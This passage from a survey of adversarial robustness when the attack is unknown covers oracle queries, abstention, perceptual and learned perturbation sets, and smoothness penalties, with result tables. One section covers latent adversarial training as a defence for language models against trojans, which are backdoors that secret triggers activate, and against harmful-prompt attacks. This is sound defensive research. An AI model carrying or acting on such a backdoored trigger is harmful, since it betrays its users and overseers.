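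A single oracle query would settle this example. The defender asks whether a model with its boundary at 0.5 withstands every change to input 0, and the answer distinguishes 0.1 from 1.2. For the general case, Lechner and colleagues take the subsets of the training data that some model can classify robustly, sort them by the size of the perturbation set involved, and run a binary search with the oracle. There are at most 2^m subsets, so the search takes at most m steps of up to m queries each, or m² queries in total. Montasser and colleagues' method, by contrast, searches through all 2^m subsets. The m² bound doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension. Building the sorted list still takes exponential computation if the defender has to go through every subset.

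The oracle also helps when the perturbation set could come from any of several ordered families. For example, a defender might know that the set is an l0, l1, l2 or l-infinity ball, but not which norm or what radius. (The l0 norm counts how many values change.) The defender trains one model for each norm, at least one of which should be robust, and uses oracle queries to combine them. Combining k models takes a number of examples that grows only with log k. Without an oracle, two families are enough to make learning impossible, as in the earlier example where the adversary could move either the A input or the B input but the defender didn't know which.

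If the adversary has more freedom, even a perfect oracle may not be enough. Suppose the adversary can move A to the right by up to a and B to the left by up to b, the defender knows neither distance, and the two regions may end up arbitrarily close together. The defender then has to find a dividing line among infinitely many possible positions, and no finite number of queries can guarantee finding it.

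*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a game similar to the one with a live attacker, in which the learner has a list of candidate perturbation sets. In each round, the adversary presents an altered input, the learner labels it, and then the adversary reveals the original input and its true label. The adversary also chooses the original inputs, whereas Montasser and colleagues' attacker receives them at random.

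If the learner knows the perturbation set, Ashkezari shows that the lowest achievable number of mistakes equals a version of the Littlestone dimension that considers pairs of original inputs the adversary could turn into the same altered input. If the learner knows only that the true set is one of finitely many candidates, the bound on mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

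Knowing the perturbation set doesn't always help in this game. On the real line with a known radius r, the adversary can present a point z and then reveal the original as either z − r with label + or z + r with label −. Either point could have been perturbed to z, so the adversary can keep splitting the possible thresholds forever, as in the Littlestone game.

### Permission to abstain

A model that may abstain from answering can be robust in cases where no ordinary model can. Lechner and colleagues count abstaining as an error only when the input is unaltered.

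In the example with two unknown distances, the defender can build a system without oracle queries by training two models, one as if only A could move and one as if only B could. The first model's boundary is next to B, and the second's is next to A. The system answers only when both models agree, so it classifies the original A and B inputs correctly and abstains in between, where an altered input could have come from either class.

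Lechner and colleagues extend the idea to a defender who knows nothing about the perturbation set. The defender answers only if every model in H that fits the unaltered training data gives the same answer. Their guarantee needs a finite disagreement coefficient, which measures how large the region where nearly correct models disagree can get relative to their error rate. The coefficient is at most 2 for thresholds on a line. A large neural network can probably fit the training pictures in many ways that disagree about new ones, so a defender using this rule might refuse to answer on almost every input.

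The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the perturbation set may include harmless changes, and the system isn't penalized for refusing to answer on them. A system that reads road signs could get a perfect score by answering correctly on the original photographs and refusing every slightly dimmed one. An adversary who only wanted to stop it from working could do so by dimming the photographs slightly.

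In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced Rejectron, an algorithm that assumes no perturbation set. It receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen in any way. As Montasser (2023) describes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Rejectron first trains a model h on the labelled data. It then searches the model class H for other models that mostly agree with h on the training inputs but disagree with it on many test inputs, and rejects the test inputs where they disagree.

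For a class of finite VC dimension d, Rejectron makes few errors on the test batch and rejects few inputs from the training distribution. The parameter that balances errors against rejections is √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%. The guarantee also covers attackers who don't start from an original input, such as the malware writers Gilmer and colleagues describe.

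Rejectron may still refuse most of the batch if most of it is adversarial. It also needs all the test inputs before it answers any, so it can't be used in a system that has to respond to each input as it arrives.

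## Can training on an approximation protect against the real attack?

A defender who can neither describe nor query the real attack P can still use full-knowledge methods by running them on a stand-in, P′. Dai and Mittal call this perturbation modelling. The guarantees for learning from an attack program cover only P′, so the evidence that the model will also withstand P comes from experiments.

### A distance based on a network's features

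An image classifier computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures by their activations instead of their pixels. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS to approximate the set of changes that people can't see.

Each layer of the network produces a grid with several numbers at every position. LPIPS rescales the numbers at each position so that their l2 length is 1, and divides them by the square root of the number of positions in the grid. It then joins the results from all layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two pictures is

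d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

For example, suppose a layer produces the numbers (3, 4) at some position in the original picture, and rescaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8). If the altered picture produces (6, 8) there, the rescaled numbers are the same and the difference is zero. If it produces (4, 3), the rescaled numbers are (0.8, 0.6), a difference of about 0.28. If every position in five layers differed by that much, the LPIPS distance would be about 0.63.

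To check whether LPIPS agrees with human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths each. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Even distances computed with an untrained network matched people's answers better than l2 distance did.

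### Searching within an LPIPS limit

The perturbation set now contains every picture x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Searching this set is harder than searching an lp ball, because there is no simple formula for moving a picture back inside the limit. The strongest search that Laidlaw and colleagues developed, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), adds a penalty for leaving the set. It looks for the x′ that maximises

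m(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where m(x′) is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by ten whenever a search ends outside the limit. After five searches, it pulls the picture back inside if necessary.

LPA is too slow for training, so perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version. The faster version runs one search, during which λ rises from 1 to 10, and skips the final correction, so some training images lie outside the stated limit. Otherwise PAT works like ordinary adversarial training. The network that measures LPIPS can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier being trained. If it is the classifier, the perturbation set changes as the classifier learns.

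The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues trained the model with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained the others. All the PAT models here use AlexNet to measure distance. The tests use an l-infinity limit of 8/255, an l2 limit of 1 and an LPA limit of 0.5, and the union covers every attack except LPA.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
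|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| all four, MAX | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, limit 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| LPIPS, limit 0.7 | 80.0% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| LPIPS, limit 1.0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

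At limit 1, PAT has a higher union accuracy than MAX, which was trained on all four test attacks. It is also more accurate under StAdv than a model trained only on StAdv, which scored 53.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that a wider range of changes in training helps even against a single attack. They trained another StAdv model at twice the usual limit, and it scored 76.1% under StAdv at the usual limit.

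PAT compares less favourably with MAX than the union scores suggest. The PAT model misclassifies 28.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 16.0% for MAX. The MAX model from 2025 described earlier also reached a union accuracy of 37.44% against the same four types of attack, though with an l2 limit half as large. PAT's main advantage is probably speed, since Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT models took about a quarter as long to train as MAX.

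On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best PAT model had a union accuracy of 32.5% against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for l2 training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, slightly below the 75.3% of the l2-trained model.

### Did perceptual training meet the test attacks in advance?

Laidlaw and colleagues' own measurements support Dai and colleagues' objection that the LPIPS set already contains many of the attacks used to test PAT. The CIFAR-10 test attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, measured with AlexNet, which is only 13% above the limit of 1 used to train the best model. Some of the training pictures also exceeded that limit. With a training limit of 0.5, the average test attack's distance is more than twice the limit, and union accuracy is only 2.1%.

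The training pictures that fall outside the limit also affect robustness. When Laidlaw and colleagues brought them within the limit for a model that measured LPIPS with its own features, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. The nominal limit therefore understates the changes that PAT trains on.

Defenders model perturbations to get this overlap, because a good approximation should contain the real attack. But the overlap also means that PAT's scores can't be used to predict how the model would do against an attack that lies mostly outside the LPIPS set, such as a visible patch.

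The last model in the table was trained at a limit of 1, but LPA at half that limit reduces its accuracy to 9.8%. The faster search used in training probably misses many of the changes that LPA finds. Adding a smoothness penalty to the training raises the model's accuracy under LPA.

Many of those changes are hard to see. In the human study, participants called 27% of picture pairs "different" when LPA had altered one picture at a limit of 0.5, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. On ImageNet-100, the dataset used in the study, LPA at the same limit cut the best PAT model's accuracy to 2.4%. An adversary restricted to changes that most viewers miss could therefore defeat this model on most pictures.

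### Learning the perturbation set from pairs

A defender may have examples of an alteration, such as photographs of the same street with and without fog, but no formula for it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a generator on such pairs and uses its output as the perturbation set.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. For an original picture x and its altered version x̃, they work as follows:

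1. The encoder sees both pictures and produces a probability distribution over codes z, which are short lists of numbers describing the alteration.
2. The prior network sees only x and predicts a distribution over codes, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
3. The decoder g takes x and a code, and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises any difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. This keeps the codes for real alterations close to μ(x), so the defender can define the perturbation set as the pictures produced by nearby codes:

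S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }.

Adversarial training then runs PGD on u instead of on the pixels. Wong and Kolter choose ε just large enough to include the average code of every altered picture in a separate validation set. They prefer a perturbation set that is too large to one that leaves out real alterations.

Both pictures in a pair must show the same thing, and the pairs must include the kinds of alteration that the adversary will use. After seeing fog and blur, the generator can blend them, but its training doesn't teach it to shift pixels if no pair shows a shift. The method doesn't assume a particular type of alteration, and the pairs don't have to fool any model. An unaltered original helps, but the generator can also learn from two altered versions of the same picture.

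Wong and Kolter propose two tests of the result. The "necessary subset" test checks whether S(x) contains a close match for each real altered picture. The "sufficient likelihood" test checks whether the generator gives real alterations a high probability, which matters if the defender trains on random samples from it. They prove that a generator passes both tests if it does well enough on its training objective. The theorems don't rule out that S(x) also contains pictures that no real alteration would produce.

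They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with twelve corruptions, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The "unseen" column below covers three corruptions left out of training. The last column gives accuracy when PGD searches the learned set up to ε = 10.2, which covers the codes of about three quarters of the corrupted images.

| Training data | Clean | Corrupted | Unseen | PGD in learned set |
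|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean pictures | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| l2 attacks | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 20.6% |
| corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| random samples from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD on the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Training on the generator's output gave better results than training on the corrupted pictures, even when the models were tested on ordinary corruptions. This is good evidence that the generator adds useful variety. The last column is weaker evidence about a real adversary, because the same generator supplied both the training and test attacks. The three unseen corruptions were real, but nobody had optimised them to fool the model, and one of them, Gaussian blur, resembles the defocus blur used in training.

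A second experiment used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The model had to label each pixel by material, such as fabric or plastic. Training directly on the photographs gave 27.1% accuracy under the worst lighting that PGD could find, and adversarial training on the generator raised this to 35.4%. But it lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%. A defender who expects varied lighting but no adversary would do better training on the photographs alone.

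Randomized smoothing also works with the generator if the defender adds the noise to the codes. Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test pictures for every code up to ε = 3.9. That limit includes most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, snow and frost. The certificate applies only to pictures that the decoder can produce, so it doesn't cover a real blurred photograph that may differ slightly from the nearest picture it can produce.

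Dai and Mittal class this work as full knowledge, which fits because Wong and Kolter used the same learned set in training and testing. In 2022, Dai and Mittal suggested using generative models under partial knowledge and described this as unexplored. Wong and Kolter had expected other kinds of generator to improve on theirs. A diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step, might produce more realistic fog than their decoder. But if it were trained on the same pairs, it would be no better at representing alterations missing from those pairs.

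### Noise that doesn't imitate an attack

A generator can also help without imitating the adversary. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, train one to produce whatever noise makes the classifier more robust. The defender starts with a list of known lp attacks and repeats these steps:

1. Draw one attack from the list at random and use it to alter a batch of pictures.
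2. Have the generator add noise to the original pictures, within the same lp limit.
3. Train a temporary copy of the classifier for one step on the noisy pictures.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce this copy's loss on the attacked pictures.
5. Train the real classifier on the attacked pictures, with a penalty if its answers differ between the original, attacked and noisy versions.

The fourth step rewards noise for its effect on training, so the noise doesn't have to resemble any attack on the list. Madaan and colleagues report that the method clearly beats earlier defences against several attacks, with little extra computation.

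The list of attacks still matters, because the generator receives feedback only from listed attacks. The method therefore uses full knowledge if the adversary uses only those attacks. The noise and the penalty may also be essential. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model by simply drawing one of four attacks at random for each step, and its union accuracy was 0.7%. However, two of those attacks were StAdv and ReColor, which may be harder to combine than lp attacks.

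### Perturbing a language model's activations

Language models have no agreed equivalent of the lp distance. Deleting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. There are also too many possible prompts for developers to search them all for ones that cause harmful answers.

Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by perturbing the model's activations instead of its input. Suppose f is the part of the model up to some layer and g is the rest, so that the whole model is h(x) = g(f(x)). Training then aims for

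min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

The search for δ can use gradients because activations are continuous even when the input is text. An attack, however it is worded, affects g only by changing f(x). If that change is no larger than ε, the loss under the attack is at most the inner maximum. A model with a low latent loss therefore resists every such attack, including ones the developer has never seen.

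This guarantee holds only if the search finds the true maximum and ε is suitable. A small edit to a prompt may change the activations by more than ε, so that training doesn't cover it. Training may also cover activations that no prompt can produce, making the task harder than necessary. The distance has no obvious human meaning, and it can change as training alters f.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues (2024) studied the method as a defence against failures that developers hadn't found before release. One example is a trojan, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in the training data, but perturbing the model's activations may produce the internal state that the trigger would cause.

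Casper and colleagues report that latent training can improve robustness to trojans and new classes of attack without examples of either. They found this in image classification, language understanding and text generation. They also found cases where methods meant to increase robustness made models more vulnerable to new failures. A defender therefore can't assume latent training will help, and should test each model on attacks left out of its training.

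*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of this training from 2024. Ordinary latent adversarial training looks for any change to the activations that raises the loss, while the targeted version looks for changes that produce a particular harmful behaviour. The developer has to know which behaviour to prevent, but not which prompts cause it. This is often more realistic, because a company can list the requests its chatbot should refuse more easily than it can list every way of wording them.

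### What makes a stand-in good?

An approximation that covers the real perturbation set is useful only if the model can resist attacks within the approximation. LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 fools the best CIFAR-10 PAT model on 90.2% of images. Even if that LPIPS set contained every change people overlook, the model's robustness on it would guarantee at most 9.8% accuracy against those changes. The model's union accuracy on the four test attacks is higher, at 27.8%, because they miss some of the damaging changes that LPA finds.

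Enlarging the set to cover more attacks can also reduce clean accuracy. Raising the LPIPS limit from 0.5 to 1 increased union accuracy by about 26 points but reduced clean accuracy by 15. Wong and Kolter's corruption model lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. Its learned set was probably easier to resist because it represented a few structured alterations instead of every change a viewer might not notice.

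The defender can measure the loss of clean accuracy before deployment by training at several limits and testing each model on new, unaltered pictures. Coverage is harder to check, because checking it requires examples of the real attack. A defender who has some can use Wong and Kolter's first test to measure how closely the learned set matches them. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average error was about 0.005. Even with an error this small, the closest match in the set may get a different label from the real picture, because adversarial perturbations are small too.

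When the defender knows the true set of perturbations, they can check how well the method approximates it. Wong and Kolter did this with handwritten digits. Their generator's error was 0.11 for digits that had been rotated, resized and moved, but at least 0.25 for l-infinity noise, so a method that learns one kind of perturbation well may learn another badly.

Without examples of the real attack, the defender has to rely on indirect evidence such as the human study of LPIPS. The study's correlation of 0.94 was calculated from averages for 21 combinations of attack and strength, not from individual pictures, so it can't show how many exceptions there are. An adversary can look for these exceptions, such as a picture that looks unchanged to people but whose AlexNet features are far from the original's, which puts it outside the LPIPS set.

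## Do smoother models resist attacks they were not trained on?

Perceptual training and learned generators are meant to bring the training perturbations closer to the adversary's. A defender can also leave the training perturbations unchanged and make the model smoother, so that small changes to its input have little effect on its output. If small l2 changes barely affect the output, pixel shifts absent from training may not affect it much either. Dai and colleagues turned this idea into a bound and a training method in 2022.

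### Variation and the loss gap

Let h(x) be the list of scores that the model gives the classes for picture x. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

This measure is the largest distance between the scores of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over all pictures. The definition also works for activations at an earlier layer, but most of the experiments use the scores.

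The bound compares L_S and L_T, the expected worst-case losses on the source and target sets. It assumes that the target contains the source, and that the loss changes by at most ρ times the distance the scores move. The number ρ is called a Lipschitz constant. It is √2 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The proof has four steps:

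1. For one example, let x₁ be the most damaging picture in T(x) and x₂ the most damaging picture in S(x). The loss gap is ℓ(h(x₁), y) − ℓ(h(x₂), y).
2. This gap is at most ρ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂.
3. Both pictures belong to T(x), because T contains S. The distance between their scores is therefore at most the largest distance between any two pictures in T(x).
4. Averaging over examples gives L_T − L_S ≤ ρ V(h, T).

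If the variation uses an earlier layer, the right-hand side also needs a factor for how much the remaining layers can stretch a difference.

Low variation alone doesn't make a model good. A classifier that gives every picture the same scores has zero variation and no loss gap on any perturbation set, but it is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Variation also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing them all by ten cuts the variation tenfold without changing any predicted labels. A defender therefore needs both low variation and low loss on the source set.

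Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which uses the largest distance in scores from any picture in T(x) to its nearest picture in S(x). This bound falls to zero when the two sets are the same, which the variation bound usually doesn't. It also gives one criterion for how close an approximation must be, namely that every target picture should have scores close to those of some source picture.

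### From source variation to target variation

A defender who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T), but can compute V(h, S). An expansion function s connects the two by guaranteeing that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every model h in the class. It must increase with its input, never fall below it, equal 0 at 0 and approach 0 as its input does. If such a function exists, a defender who lowers the variation on S also lowers the limit on the loss gap for T, even without knowing s.

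Linear models have expansion functions. Suppose a model has two inputs and two scores, with h(x) = Wx and W = diag(2, 1), so it doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Under an l2 limit of 0.5, the adversary can move the first input by 0.5 in either direction. The two resulting inputs are 1 apart and their scores are 2 apart, so the variation is 2. Under a limit of 1, the variation is 4. The function s(x) = 2x links the variations under the two limits.

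The factor of 2 also holds for every other linear model, because doubling an l2 limit always doubles the variation. The general theorem covers other lp norms and unions of two lp sets, but its bounds are looser. It multiplies the factor by the ratio of the model's largest stretch to its smallest. That ratio is 2 in this example, so the bound is 4x instead of 2x.

No expansion function s exists for models in general if S(x) contains only x itself. Every model then has zero variation on S, however much its scores change on T, and s can't bound that change because s(0) must be 0. Ordinary training on unaltered pictures is an example, because it gives the defender no measurement of smoothness.

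Nobody has proved that expansion functions exist for neural networks, and a small example shows that they can't exist for every network. Suppose every input is at 0, the source set allows moves of up to 0.5 and the target set allows moves of up to 1. A network with one unit can compute k · max(0, x − 0.5), which is 0 throughout the source set but reaches k/2 on the target set, so its source variation is zero while its target variation grows with k without limit. Any proof would have to exclude networks like this one, perhaps by showing that training doesn't produce them.

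The evidence for real networks is empirical. Dai and colleagues trained 15 CIFAR-10 networks on l2 or l-infinity attacks and saved 315 snapshots for each attack type. When they plotted target variation against source variation, all the snapshots lay under a straight line through the origin, even when StAdv was the target. They suggest this is because the networks are piecewise linear. When they trained on StAdv instead, a straight line fitted poorly because target variation rose most steeply where source variation was close to zero.

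They then used these lines to predict an upper limit on the target loss. In the table, each target set is the union of the training set and the attack shown, and the penalty is the smoothness penalty described below.

| Trained on | Attack added | Limit, no penalty | Actual | Limit, with penalty | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | l-infinity 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
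| l-infinity 8/255 | l2 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| l-infinity 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| l2 0.5 | l-infinity 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| l2 0.5 | l2 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| l2 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. Ten of the twelve upper limits are higher than that, so they don't rule out a model that guesses. The other two, both for l2 attacks of size 1, are lower than the actual loss. A correct upper limit can't be lower than the actual loss, so either the measured variation or the slope of the line must have been too small. The theory is a reason to try smoother models, but it doesn't yet give a usable guarantee for any of these networks.

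### Training with a variation penalty

Variation regularization adds the source variation to the adversarial training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ].

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 is ordinary adversarial training. To compute the penalty, the defender starts from two random points in S(x) and uses PGD to move both so that their scores get further apart. This search doesn't use the label. It can triple the computation needed for training, though a version with a single PGD step still worked for l2 training.

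Dai and colleagues tested each model on its training attack, a stronger l-infinity attack (bound 12/255), a stronger l2 attack (bound 1), StAdv and ReColor. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under all five attacks. WRN-28-10 is a wider network than ResNet-18.

| Images and network | Trained on | λ | Clean | Training attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l2 | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
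| | | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| | | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | l-infinity | 0 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 1.10% |
| | | 0.3 | 83.47% | 51.19% | 9.81% |
| | | 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 14.72% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | l2 | 0 | 60.92% | 36.01% | 0.40% |
| | | 0.75 | 51.53% | 38.26% | 3.11% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 0 | 80.56% | 49.63% | 25.68% |
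| | | 0.1 | 78.01% | 50.80% | 31.82% |

Union accuracy rises in every case, and accuracy under the training attack holds steady or improves slightly. But clean accuracy falls, and the loss grows quickly with λ. In the wider network, clean accuracy falls by about 2.5 points as union accuracy rises by the first 8.7 points, then by almost 11 more as union accuracy rises by another 4.9. Dai and colleagues suspect that a smoother model can't fit some of the pictures well.

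For the l2-trained ResNet-18, most of the improvement is against StAdv. Accuracy under the union of l2 and StAdv rises from 0.76% to 34.40%. Accuracy under the union of l2 and the stronger l-infinity attack rises only from 6.44% to 13.43%, so the l-infinity attack now lowers union accuracy the most.

These gains are unlikely to be chance, at least for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the l2-trained model's average union accuracy rose from 0.52% to 11.58%. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the lp results either, because AutoAttack's gradient-free attack found no errors that the other attacks had missed. The largest gain, against StAdv, has no such check.

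The penalty also helped the l2-trained model against several other attacks. Accuracy under Elastic, again in union with the training attack, rose from 13.49% to 25.67%. But it rose only from 0.49% to 4.12% under LPA, the strong perceptual attack.

Training on the real attacks is usually better when the defender knows them. A ResNet-18 trained with MAX on all four test attacks had a union accuracy of 27.23% against them, compared with 11.27% for the smoothed l2 model. MAX did worse than the smoothed model in the wider network (4.98% compared with 13.26%), but Dai and colleagues note that MAX's shorter training may be the reason.

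### Adding the penalty to perceptual training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) starts from a broader source set, the pictures within an LPIPS limit. Dai and colleagues added the variation penalty to it, using the CIFAR-10 tests from the original PAT experiments:

| LPIPS limit | λ | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
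| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

With the penalty, the model trained at a limit of 0.5 came within three points of the union accuracy that PAT reached at a limit of 1, and its clean accuracy was 13.5 points higher. Smoothing the model therefore gave most of the union accuracy gained by doubling the limit, with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. However, halving the penalty to λ = 0.05 gave a union accuracy of only 3.7%. Dai and colleagues didn't repeat these training runs with other seeds, so it is hard to tell how reliable the jump to 24.9% is.

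The improvement under LPA reflects resistance to a better search, not to a new kind of perturbation, because LPA searches within an LPIPS limit of 0.5, which the training set already covers. A similar effect appeared in training on ReColor. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy was 86.62% under the ten-step attack used in training and 39.11% under a hundred steps. With the penalty, its accuracy under a hundred steps was 72.92%, but its union accuracy across several attacks was still only 0.17%.

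### A bound for sets that only partly overlap

The 2022 bound requires the target to contain the source, which rules out many real mismatches, such as the one between the usual l2 and l-infinity sets. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proved a bound for any two perturbation sets C₁ and C₂. Let L₁ and L₂ be the expected worst-case losses on them, with L₁ the larger. For n randomly drawn examples, with probability at least 1 − q,

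L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average of (d₁ + d₂) + M₂ √( ln(2/q) / (2n) ).

Here d₁ is the furthest that a change in C₁ can move a picture's scores from their original values, and d₂ is the same for C₂. M₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and M₂ is the highest possible value of the loss.

The proof measures both distances from the unaltered picture. If one attack moves the scores by at most d₁ and the other by at most d₂, the two altered pictures' scores are at most d₁ + d₂ apart, whether or not the sets overlap. The last term covers sampling error and is about 1.4% of M₂ with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence.

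The same right-hand side also limits how far the loss can rise above its value on unaltered pictures when an adversary picks the worse of the two attacks each time. But d₂ depends on the unknown attack, and training can directly lower only d₁, so the defender has to hope that d₂ falls with it.

The bound is also hard to apply to accuracy because it requires a loss with a fixed maximum and a Lipschitz constant. Cross-entropy has no fixed maximum, and the classification error has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted label flips. A loss that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the correct class's score falls relative to the others would meet both conditions.

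The bound suggests a simpler penalty, adversarial l2 regularization (ALR):

R_ALR = average of the max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂.

ALR searches for one altered picture instead of two. In the linear example with a limit of 0.5, the scores move by at most 1 from their original values, so the ALR penalty is 1, while the variation is 2. The variation is always between one and two times the ALR penalty, so the two should have similar effects.

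### Random noise instead of a search

Dai and colleagues also tried penalties that need no search. They added random noise to each picture and penalised the distance between the model's scores for the original and noisy versions. They still trained the model on l2 or l-infinity attacks and used the noise only in the penalty. The table shows results for the wider CIFAR-10 network on the twelve attacks that left the unpenalised models with union accuracies near zero.

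| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | Average of twelve | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | none | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| | variation | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| | ALR | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| | uniform noise | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
| | Gaussian noise | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
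| l-infinity | none | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| | variation | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| | ALR | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| | uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| | Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

Uniform noise gives the highest union accuracy for both types of training, but it lowers accuracy under the training attack, by more than ten points for the l-infinity model. The two penalties that use a search avoid this drop. They also still help when a defender later updates the model for a new attack, whereas noise penalties generally do harm then.

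Most of the gain comes from StAdv and ReColor. Over the other ten attacks, uniform noise raises the l2 model's average by only 0.7 points and lowers the l-infinity model's average by 1.4. ALR raises the l2 model's average over the same ten attacks by 2.2 points and leaves the l-infinity model's almost unchanged. Smoothness therefore seems to help much less against attacks such as Snow or Kaleidoscope than against StAdv and ReColor.

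Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks without adversarial examples. They used manifold regularization, which assumes that natural data lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input, and penalises a model whose output changes sharply between neighbouring points. Photographs have few close neighbours, so their method creates them.

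For each picture x, the method moves every colour value up or down by the same amount ε, choosing the direction at random. Call this change p. The training loss then includes two penalties that compare x + p with x − p:

- The first is the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two pictures.
- The second is the number of internal units that are on for one picture and off for the other. If none differ, the network is linear along the whole line between the two pictures.

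A linear score shows why random changes can help against chosen ones. With the weights (3, 4) from the earlier example and ε = 1, the score differs between x + p and x − p by either 14 or 2, depending on the random signs. The average squared difference is (196 + 4)/2 = 100, which is 4ε² times the squared l2 length of the weights. Penalising this average shortens the weight vector, whose length determines how far an l2 attack can move the score. Training with random noise can therefore improve resistance without searching for the worst direction. The relationship is less direct in a deep network, because its slope varies with the input.

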